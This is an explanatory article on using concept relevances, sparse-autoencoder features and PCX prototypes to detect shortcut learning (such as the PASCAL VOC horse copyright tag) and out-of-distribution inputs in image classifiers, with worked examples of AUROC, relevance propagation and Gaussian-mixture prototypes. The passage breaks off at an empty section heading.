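# Using concept-based and prototype-based global explanations to detect shortcuts and out-of-distribution inputs

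## What shortcuts, unfamiliar inputs and global explanations are

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The best-known example is a copyright tag on photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. Both had learned the twenty object classes of PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to summary statistics of small image patches. The two did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking horse pictures above the rest,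 was 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier.

The researchers then identified the pixels that contributed most to the label "horse". For the neural network, these pixels were on the horse and its rider, but for the Fisher vector classifier they were often in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers erased it from one of them, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". The tag had been in a widely used benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed it.

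Researchers call this kind of failure "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in early twentieth-century Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small, involuntary movements of the people around him. The horse stopped answering correctly when he could not see the questioner's face.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) describes two ways that shortcuts get into data. Careless collection can introduce them, as with the horse tag, or they can reflect real patterns in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a model meant to tell them apart can classify many of them correctly from the background alone. The paper adds that the task determines which features are spurious. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be relevant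 and the bird would be spurious. Inspecting a model therefore can't show which features are spurious unless a person specifies what the model is for. Some models also don't use the shortcuts in their training data, as the neural network's steady output on horses shows.

Test accuracy does not expose a shortcut that is also present in the test data. Developers usually make a test set by holding back part of the collection they train on. In PASCAL VOC, the tag therefore appeared on about a fifth of the test horses too, and relying on it gave correct answers there. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which scores stay high through model selection and testing, then drop on data where the correlation has changed or disappeared. Comparing the two classifiers class by class would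 not have exposed the shortcut either, because they differed most on classes such as birds (45.90 against 80.77) and dogs, and hardly at all on horses.

Shortcuts also occur in audio data. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a study in which Liu and colleagues identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent segments of speech recordings. But most of the evidence on concept-based and prototype-based explanations comes from image classifiers.

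### Out-of-distribution inputs

A classifier with ten classes will assign one of them to any picture, often confidently, even if the picture shows none of them. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Data can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces classes the model was not trained on, such as an apple shown to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane and truck. Covariate shift changes how known classes look, for example when a photograph of a dog is blurred.

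Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus on whether images like the blurred dog count as OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, treat the picture as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer and a good model should give it. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat corrupted photographs as OOD, so they credit a detector for flags that OpenOOD v1.5 would count as mistakes. A medical example supports treating such images as OOD. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count photographs of skin lesions with ink marks as OOD for a classifier that has seen only unmarked skin. The ink does not change the diagnosis, but it makes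 the classifier's predictions worse.

OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs are clearly different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues class other small pictures of objects, such as bottles, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. This division is hard to draw for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 very diverse classes, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Low scores on ImageNet's near-OOD datasets are therefore partly a result of how the datasets were grouped.

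A detector gives each input a score for familiarity, and its user picks a threshold below which the system raises a flag. Two measures of accuracy recur in the literature:

- **AUROC** is the probability that a random ID input gets a more "familiar" score than a random OOD input. Chance is 50%. Suppose three ID pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD pictures score 0.6 and 0.3. That makes six possible pairs, and the ID picture scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.
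- **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With 100 ID pictures, the threshold goes where 95 of them pass. If 10 out of 40 OOD pictures also pass, the FPR95 is 25%.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. On NINCO, a hand-curated near-OOD dataset for ImageNet, Karmacharya and colleagues' detector reaches an AUROC of 87.3% with one of their two networks, yet it accepts 47.8% of the OOD pictures at the 95% threshold. FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

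### Layers, activations and heatmaps

A neural network computes its answer in a series of steps called layers, each containing many units called neurons. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer, using weights learned during training, to produce a new number called its activation. A layer with 512 neurons turns a picture into a list of 512 activations. It is often useful to treat this list as a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

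A heatmap colours each part of one picture by how much it contributed to the model's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score backwards, layer by layer, among the units that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output, so if the score for "horse" is 10 and the tag's pixels receive 7, the tag accounts for seven tenths of the score.

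Heatmaps show where the important pixels are, but not what the model has recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker whose heatmap is brightest around the black eye and a red stripe on the head. The heatmap doesn't show whether the model used the stripe's colour, its shape, or both, so the reader has to guess.

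### Local and global explanations, concepts and prototypes

A heatmap is a local explanation because it covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers a model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset. Inferring a global explanation from heatmaps by eye is laborious and unreliable. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical example of two cat heatmaps, one brighter at the ears, to show how hard it is to tell from them how important ears are to the class "cat". The paper's method measures a concept's importance with one number per class, for example the fraction of zebra pictures in which the concept "striped" raises the score for "zebra".

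In this literature, a concept is a human-understandable feature, such as "fur", "red spot" or "water", tied to a neuron or to a direction in a layer's activation space. Most of the newer explanations describe a model in terms of concepts. How strongly a concept is active is easy to confuse with concept relevance, which is how much the concept contributes to one particular output. For example, a neuron for water can be highly active on a seaside photograph but contribute almost nothing to the answer "dog".

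A prototype describes a typical combination of concepts. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which fits a statistical model to the concept relevances of each class and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. In the paper's flamingo class, one prototype represents birds standing in water, for which "water", "feather" and "red color" are all relevant. Others represent groups of flamingos and close-ups of heads. Each prototype is a list of numbers, so people view it through the training picture closest to it.

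The word "prototype" has an older meaning in the same field. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with patches it has learned from the training data, such as a particular beak or wing. They called these learned patches prototypes. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), who survey this family of models in *This looks like what?*, note that "part-prototype" would be the accurate term but use "prototype" for brevity. These networks need their part-prototypes to reach an answer, and a developer has to train them that way from the start. A PCX prototype is a summary computed from an ordinary network after training, without changing the network's predictions.

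### One description, two uses

A summary of how a model normally decides helps a person find shortcuts and a program detect out-of-distribution inputs. The person checks the summary for concepts that should not affect the decision. Dreyer and colleagues did this for ImageNet's "carton" class and found that the most characteristic concept of its prototype was a grey watermark of Chinese characters laid over the entire picture. The program compares each new prediction with the same summary and flags the input if the pattern of concept relevance is too unusual for the predicted class.

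This works for OOD inputs because they should depart from the model's normal behaviour, but a shortcut may be part of that behaviour. A carton photograph with the watermark lies close to the prototype, so its score looks normal even though the model is relying on the watermark. Dreyer and colleagues observe that the usual way to look for shortcuts has been to study outliers. Such a search can miss a common shortcut, such as the horse tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses, they found four ways of recognising a horse. Two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The remaining two used a horse with its rider, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

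Rarer shortcuts turn up among the outliers. In the carton class, Dreyer and colleagues also found a cluster of unusual predictions for boxes with cats in them, where features of the cat raised the model's confidence in "carton". When they increased the number of prototypes, these images got their own prototype. The same shortcut can therefore appear as an outlier or as a prototype, depending on how common it is and how many prototypes are used for the class.

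A shortcut can probably also help an OOD input pass as familiar. The features that lead the classifier to label the sports car with the pasted tag a horse would look much the same as those behind its label for a tagged horse. Anthony and colleagues cite evidence of a similar effect in detectors that use the model's confidence as their score. These detectors are more likely to miss an unfamiliar object in the picture if it happens to push the model towards a confident answer.

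"Normal" here means normal for the training data, and deciding whether the normal behaviour is also right takes information from outside that data. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts. It defines them as features that the model relies on and that rarely occur with the class "in the unbiased environment", so someone still has to decide what an unbiased environment contains.

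### How the methods developed

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues presented in 2018, lets a user define a concept with example pictures and measure its influence on a class, but the user must already suspect the concept. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), published by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, removed that requirement by clustering the heatmaps of many predictions, though the user still had to work out what each cluster had in common. In 2023, Achtibat and colleagues published Concept Relevance Propagation, which splits the heatmap of a single prediction into one heatmap per concept. PCX followed later that year and collected the concept relevances of a whole class into prototypes. Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek helped develop SpRAy, Concept Relevance Propagation and PCX, so much of the early evidence for these methods comes from their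 inventors. The published version of PCX treats each neuron as one concept. More recent work often uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, which people then interpret as concepts. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied SAEs, already used on language models, to vision models. *BlueGlass* (2025) reported an SAE feature for hands in an object detector that may lead the detector to report knives and phones that are not in the picture. In 2026, Karmacharya and colleagues used SAE features to score inputs as ID or OOD.

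## Describing a prediction by the concepts it uses

Comparing a prediction with a model's usual behaviour requires describing the prediction as a list of numbers, one per concept. Making the list requires choosing which layer to read, which directions in that layer count as concepts, and whether each number measures how active a concept was or how much it contributed to the answer.

### Which directions count as concepts

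Let a(x) be the activations of one layer for a picture x, written as a column of n numbers, one per neuron. Most methods try to write this column as a weighted sum of concept directions:

a(x) = U ν(x)

Each column of the matrix U is the direction of one concept, and ν(x) lists how much of each concept the picture has. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the chosen concepts have the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The activations (2, 2, 5) are 2 times the first direction plus 5 times the second. But no weighted sum of the directions gives (2, 3, 5), because the first direction always adds the same amount to the first two neurons and the second adds nothing to them. The closest is (2.5, 2.5, 5), which loses the difference between the first two neurons. The equation is exact for every picture only if weighted sums of the directions can produce all the activations that the layer produces.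 Otherwise it is an approximation, and the description omits part of the activations.

The simplest way to make it exact is to treat every neuron as its own concept, so that U is the identity matrix and ν(x) is a(x). Dreyer and colleagues chose this option for PCX. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, "neuron" here means a filter, and its responses at all positions count together. Using single neurons requires no example pictures, extra training or names in advance. But one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and one concept can spread over several neurons. In ImageNet's "carton" class, for example, Dreyer and colleagues found a relevant neuron that they read as "spider webs (thin lines)" but think probably also responds to the writing on boxes and to the watermark. Someone who saw only the name "spider webs" could easily miss the watermark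 shortcut.

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a concept that a person chooses in advance. To get a CAV for "striped", Kim and colleagues collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and run both sets through the network. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The concept does not have to be one of the model's classes or appear in its training data, and a few examples can be enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, Kim and colleagues confirmed that "arms" matter to a network's "dumbbell" class.

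However, a CAV cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and a few CAVs leave most of a layer's activations undescribed. Any set of pictures, even a random one, also produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and discard it unless the results are consistent. This check removed a CAV for "dotted" that had seemed important for zebras in one layer.

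Matrix factorisation finds directions without predefined concepts. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) takes all the pictures that a model assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, because the aim is to understand the model and not the labels. It cuts the pictures into crops and records the activations for each crop. An algorithm then fits a small number of directions, and an amount of each direction for every crop, to reproduce the recorded activations with the smallest squared error. Neither the directions nor the amounts can be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other out, and each crop becomes a sum of parts. For the class "chain saw", the parts looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To describe a new picture, the algorithm keeps the directions fixed and solves only for the amounts.

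In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traced the error mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". The "ski pants" concept comes from training pictures of people clearing snow.

CRAFT needs pictures but no concept labels, and the user has to set the number of concepts. It also needs activations that are never negative, as in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The equation is only approximate here, so CRAFT may miss a concept that appears in few crops. The solution is also generally not unique, so another run could divide the same activations into different concepts.

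Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts help people. Participants saw pictures with a model's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for new pictures. For a husky-or-wolf classifier with a known bias, participants given CRAFT's explanations were right 91% to 97% of the time across three sessions. Those given the best of six heatmap methods were right 78% to 86% of the time, and those given no explanation 56% to 66%. For a classifier of fossil leaves, CRAFT was about as useful as the best heatmaps. For a classifier of two fox species, participants did worse with CRAFT (49% to 57%) than with no explanation (59% to 62%), and no method clearly helped. CRAFT was therefore most useful when the model relied on something simple that people could recognise once shown it.

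Sparse autoencoders also find their own directions, but they usually cover a whole dataset instead of one class. An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations a into a list of features z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from z:

z = σ(E(a − b)), â = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of weights, b is a fixed offset, and σ keeps only some of the features active. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between a and â. In a top-k SAE, σ sets all but the k largest features to zero, while other designs penalise the use of many features. The columns of D take the place of U and the features z that of ν(x), so the description is again approximate.

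Karmacharya and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of four layers of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They trained the SAEs on activations for the whole ImageNet training set. Each SAE had 2,048 features, of which 128 could be active at once in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. SAEs don't require anyone to name concepts in advance, but training them takes a lot of computing power, and some features are "dead", meaning they never become active.

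Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list three known ways in which SAE features depart from human concepts:

- **Splitting:** one concept breaks up into several features. "Striped belly" might become one feature for stripes and another for bellies.
- **Absorption:** a general feature stays silent in cases that a more specialised feature covers. A "dog" feature might not respond to huskies if there is a "husky" feature.
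- **Composition:** concepts that often occur together merge into one feature.

Composition is probably the most serious problem for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut by definition occurs together with its class. If a watermark appears mainly on cartons, the SAE could merge the watermark and the carton into one feature, which a person might label "carton".

We can check how much a set of concepts leaves out by rebuilding the activations from the concepts alone and testing how well the classifier still works. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, do this with a measure called completeness, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Completeness is the classifier's accuracy above chance with the rebuilt activations, divided by its accuracy above chance with the original ones. Suppose a ten-class model is right 90% of the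 time with the original activations and 74% with the rebuilt ones. Chance is 10%, so the completeness is (74 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.8. A high value means that the concepts retain the information the classifier needs, though people may not be able to understand them.

### Activation or relevance

The next choice is whether to record each concept's activation or its relevance. The difference matters for finding shortcuts, because a horse classifier may well detect copyright tags without using them.

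The usual relevance formulas are easiest to derive for single neurons. If the score y for a class were a plain weighted sum of the activations, y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, neuron i would contribute wᵢaᵢ. The later layers of a real network are more complicated. With ReLU, however, they behave like a weighted sum plus a constant as long as the activations change only slightly. The weight of neuron i in this sum is the gradient ∂y/∂aᵢ, the rate at which the score changes with that neuron's activation. Using the gradient as the weight gives the formula called Input×Gradient:

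relevance of neuron i = aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the score, as in the horse heatmaps. Neuron i passes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer, and these inputs add up to j's total, zⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, it is natural to give neuron i the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of it. The trouble comes when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 5 and −4.99, the total is 0.01 and the fractions are 500 and −499. The epsilon rule avoids this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small number ε:

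relevance passed from j to i = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the fractions in the example shrink to about 45 and −45. The relevance Rᵢ of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from every neuron j. The shares add up to slightly less than the full score because ε absorbs a little at each step.

In a ReLU network without offsets, the epsilon rule gives almost the same result as Input×Gradient if ε is tiny. An active ReLU neuron passes its total zⱼ on unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ. If Rⱼ equals aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ, then aⱼ and zⱼ cancel, and neuron i receives aᵢ × wᵢⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ from neuron j. By the chain rule, these contributions add up over all j to aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests, the two formulas were nearly interchangeable on the convolutional ReLU networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They differed more on EfficientNet-B0, which uses a different activation function.

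A two-neuron version of the seaside example shows the calculation. A photograph of a dog by the sea activates a "water" neuron at 8 and a "fur" neuron at 2. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0 × water + 3 × fur, which is 6. The relevance of water is 8 × 0 = 0, and the relevance of fur is 2 × 3 = 6. Water is four times as active as fur but contributes nothing to the score. The epsilon rule gives the same relevances because water contributes 0 and fur contributes 6 out of a total of 6.

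A concept's relevance also depends on the class being scored, while its activation does not. If the score for "ship" is the water activation minus the fur activation, then in the same photograph water has a relevance of 8 and fur has −2.

Scores vary in size from picture to picture, so Dreyer and colleagues divide each relevance by the sum of the absolute values. For "ship" that sum is 10, and the description becomes 0.8 for water and −0.2 for fur. For "dog" it is 0 and 1. The absolute values add up to one, so people can read them as percentages. Dividing by the ordinary sum would fail when positive and negative relevances nearly cancel. However, the normalisation discards the total amount of evidence. Activations of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the same description as 8 and 2, even though the scores are ten times smaller.

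Kim and colleagues' TCAV score measures whether more of a concept would raise the score for a class. For each picture of the class, they compute how fast the class score changes as the activations move along the CAV, which is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this number is positive. The consistency test compares the TCAV scores from the repeated runs with 0.5, the value expected if the concept raises the class score as often as it lowers it.

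TCAV counts only the direction of the change, so a concept that raises every picture's score by a tiny amount gets the maximum score of 1. TCAV can also give a high score to a concept that is absent from the pictures. In the example above, fur would have no relevance in a dog photograph where its activation is zero, but more fur would still raise the "dog" score. A high TCAV score therefore shows that a class is sensitive to a concept, but relevance is needed to tell whether a particular prediction used it.

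TCAV can still expose a model's errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2.

Gradients are also noisy in large networks, especially far from the output. Instead of using gradients, Fel and colleagues multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, repeat this many times with new numbers, and measure how the output varies. A concept's importance, called its total Sobol index, is the share of this variation that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others. When they removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with TCAV's. However, their method needs many runs through the later layers, while LRP gives the relevances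 for every layer in a single backward pass.

### Which layer to read

The concepts available to explain a network's prediction depend on the layer. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could recognise a concept from each layer's activations. Colours were easy to recognise throughout the network, but objects and people became easier to recognise in later layers. The layers also differed in which concepts affected the prediction. "Striped" influenced the "zebra" score from early layers onwards, whereas the influence of a concept for a person's race on the "ping-pong ball" score grew towards the output.

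Near the output, separate concepts blend into one because a classifier has to bring all pictures of a class together by its last layer. When a concept is hard to understand, Fel and colleagues split it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising the activations of those crops in an earlier layer.

To test this, they showed people five crops, one of which belonged to a different concept, and asked for the odd one out. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. Non-experts' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, which was statistically significant. The gain is modest. Random guessing would succeed only 20% of the time, so even the original concepts were fairly coherent.

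Achtibat and colleagues show a similar breakdown for one prediction by following relevance from a neuron into earlier layers. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a neuron for "animal on branch" depended on earlier neurons for horizontal wood, knobbly brown shapes and colourful feathers. Such a breakdown can help detect shortcuts because it shows whether a neuron with a sensible name depends mostly on the background.

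There is no agreed rule for choosing a layer. PCX uses the last convolutional layer in its comparison with other OOD detectors, while Karmacharya and colleagues average over four layers because different kinds of unfamiliar input stand out at different depths. When looking for shortcuts, it seems sensible to check early layers for colours and textures as well as later layers for objects such as cats or people.

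### How concepts get a meaning

All of these methods except CAVs produce directions without names. People usually interpret a direction by looking at the pictures that activate it most, but Achtibat and colleagues point out that these may not be the pictures in which the model uses it. Their alternative, Relevance Maximization, picks the pictures in which a neuron was most relevant to a given class. For one neuron in a VGG-16 network and the class "dog", it returned 12 crops of fur. It can return different pictures for the same neuron and another class, which shows whether the model uses the neuron differently for that class.

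Concept Relevance Propagation then shows where the concept is in a particular picture. It runs LRP backwards from the class score to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but one neuron there to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting heatmap contains only the relevance that passed through that neuron. This resolves much of the ambiguity in the woodpecker heatmap. Neurons for "red spot" and "black eyes" accounted for the bright area on the head, but the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage. The heatmaps also showed that the model used a strip of red in the tail feathers. But Achtibat and colleagues chose the concept names themselves, based on what they call their "subjective understanding" of the example pictures.

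Naming thousands of SAE features by hand would take too long, so researchers increasingly use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Karmacharya and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a grid of the pictures that most activate a feature, with the strength of each activation, and asked for a one-sentence description. The prompt included sample answers such as "white and brown dogs". Features in later layers tended to get more abstract labels.

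They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether the labels of a picture's most active features fit the picture. The labels fitted in-distribution pictures more often than either kind of OOD picture, and the gap was larger in later layers. This is some evidence that the labels mean something, since random labels would fit all the pictures equally badly, but it is weak evidence that any particular label is right. The same model wrote and judged the labels, and it was told to reject only those that clearly did not fit. A feature that responds to grass could get the label "grazing animals" and pass on nearly every picture. Labels based on the strongest activations also give little information about what makes a feature weakly active.

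Two other papers try to improve on this. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also shows a vision-language model contrasting examples when it names a feature, and applies this to ordinary neurons, SAE features and skin-lesion images. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) needs no separate labelling model. CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so a feature in a sparse version of it can be named after the words that activate it most. The paper reports that words and pictures agree for most features, and supports this mainly with examples. The agreement can be loose. For a feature named "British", the pictures show currency, buildings and food, while the top words are mostly names of cities.

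### Testing SAE features against human annotations

In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues published the most careful test of whether SAE features match human concepts. They compared features with existing human annotations, so the test does not depend on a language model's labels. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two general-purpose vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using two datasets. CUB contains bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of each body part, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They tried four SAE designs and six sizes, from 128 to 4,096 features.

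They first looked for the features that match each attribute. They treated a feature as either on or off in each picture and measured the match with the F1 score, which combines two percentages. Suppose 100 pictures show a striped belly, and a feature is on in 80 pictures, 60 of which are among the 100. Then 75% of its activations are correct and it finds 60% of the striped bellies, for an F1 of 0.67. Because of splitting, they also let several features together stand for one attribute.

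A match can still be a coincidence, or the feature may respond to something that usually accompanies the attribute. In the second step, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. After removing faulty edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds with one attribute changed and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the features for "striped" should switch on and the features for "solid" should switch off. The score adds the rates of these two changes and subtracts the rates of changes in the wrong direction. If the right features switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.9 out of 2. The maximum for scenes is 1 because objects are only removed.

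The features matched human concepts better than chance. Both measures fell sharply for an SAE with random weights, and the score on edited pictures fell almost to zero. Some measures that other researchers use failed this check. One gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones, so earlier claims based on such measures deserve some suspicion.

But the match was far from complete. With up to ten features per object on COCO, one SAE design beat an untrained SAE by 0.34 in F1 at 256 features and by 0.40 at 2,048. All the designs still scored well below a linear classifier trained directly on each attribute, so the vision models contained information that the SAEs did not turn into separate features. A person who looks at one feature at a time will also often see only part of a concept. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half of the attributes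 used five or fewer, and a few needed more than ten.

The features were also not very selective. When an edit changed one attribute, the features for other attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but for birds it is about one in five. They estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs that were not manually reviewed are faulty, which may explain some of the switching.

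Some concepts had poor matches. The best match for "sports ball" in one SAE was a feature whose top four pictures were all about tennis, including one with no visible ball. The feature for orange upper parts responded to orange birds in general. "Purple underparts", which is rare in the data, had no good match. The tennis case is the most worrying for finding shortcuts, because someone who trusted the name "sports ball" would conclude that a model was using the ball when it might be using the court.

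Larger SAEs often matched the annotations more closely but responded less well to the edits, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Overfitting may explain part of the decline on birds, because CUB has only about 6,000 training pictures, but most of the designs also declined on COCO at the largest sizes. The study is limited to SAEs that describe general-purpose models, not trained classifiers, and to concepts that somebody has annotated, which do not include watermarks or image blur.

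The number of active features mattered too. With SAEs of 1,024 features, Klotz and colleagues got the best overall results when 16 or 32 features (at most 3%) were active at once. Karmacharya and colleagues allow up to 19%, and their OOD detection kept improving until about 448 features were active. The two studies used different models and data, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that the best SAE for detecting unfamiliar inputs may not be the easiest for a person to understand.

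## Summarising a class by its typical predictions

A concept relevance vector describes one prediction. To describe a whole class, PCX groups the vectors of the class's training pictures and keeps one typical vector per group. Dreyer and colleagues do this for each class separately, in four steps:

1. Run the training pictures of the class through the network.
2. For each picture, compute the relevance of every neuron in one layer to the class score. Add up each neuron's relevance over all positions in the picture, then divide by the sum of the absolute values.
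3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors, with a number of Gaussians that the user chooses.
4. Take the mean of each Gaussian as a prototype, and show the training picture whose vector is closest to it.

The training picture closest to a prototype only approximates it. The prototype is a mean that probably matches no picture exactly, and the closest picture will also contain details unrelated to the group. Looking at several pictures at once is safer. Dreyer and colleagues often show six per prototype, sometimes with the prototype's most relevant concepts.

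### The mixture and the assignment rule

A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution, densest at its mean and thinner further away. With several concepts, it also has a covariance matrix, which records how much each concept's relevance varies from picture to picture and which relevances rise and fall together. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of such distributions. For a vector ν of n concept relevances, the density for one class is

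p(ν) = λ₁p₁(ν) + λ₂p₂(ν) + …

The weights λᵢ are never negative and add up to one. Gaussian i has the mean μᵢ, the covariance matrix Σᵢ and the density

pᵢ(ν) = exp(−dᵢ²/2) / √((2π)ⁿ det Σᵢ), where dᵢ² = (ν − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (ν − μᵢ)

The number dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far ν is from the mean in units of the group's spread. If the concepts are uncorrelated, we get dᵢ² by dividing each concept's deviation by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

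The usual fitting algorithm is expectation-maximization. *Gaussian mixture models*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, describes how the algorithm starts from rough centres and computes the probability that each vector came from each Gaussian. The algorithm then adjusts the Gaussians to make the data more likely given those probabilities, and repeats both steps. It always converges, but only to a local optimum, so a different start can produce different prototypes.

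To assign a prediction to a prototype, PCX picks the Gaussian with the highest density, searching over every prototype i of every class k:

ρ*(ν) = argmaxₖ,ᵢ log pᵢᵏ(ν)

This rule omits the weights λᵢ, so it does not favour prototypes that represent more pictures. PCX assigns a prediction to a class by comparing the log-densities of the whole mixtures, log pᵏ(ν). It later uses the same log-density as the familiarity score for new inputs.

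An invented example shows how the rule works. Take three of a flamingo model's many concepts and a mixture of two prototypes with equal weights:

| Prototype | Red | Feather | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: birds in water | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B: heads in close-up | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Every standard deviation is 0.05, and there are no correlations. The three concepts account for all the relevance in A and 85% of it in B, where the rest goes to concepts that the example leaves out, such as the beak.

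Suppose a picture has the relevances (0.32, 0.28, 0.35). It is 0.4, −0.4 and −1 standard deviations from A, so its squared distance is 0.16 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.32. It is −1.6, −2.4 and 6 standard deviations from B, so its squared distance is 2.56 + 5.76 + 36 = 44.32. Both Gaussians have the same spread, so the picture belongs to the closer one, A. Its density under A is about two billion times its density under B.

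The example also shows why one average per class may not be enough. The midpoint of A and B is (0.35, 0.35, 0.225), a flamingo with a moderate amount of water. A single Gaussian fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of picture would be densest at this point, so such a picture would count as the most typical flamingo, although its water relevance is 3.5 standard deviations from both groups. Karmacharya and colleagues' detector could have this problem because it summarises each class by one mean SAE code per layer.

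In practice, concept relevances are probably correlated. The normalisation fixes their total, so when the relevance of water is higher, the relevance of other concepts is usually lower.

### What prototypes look like

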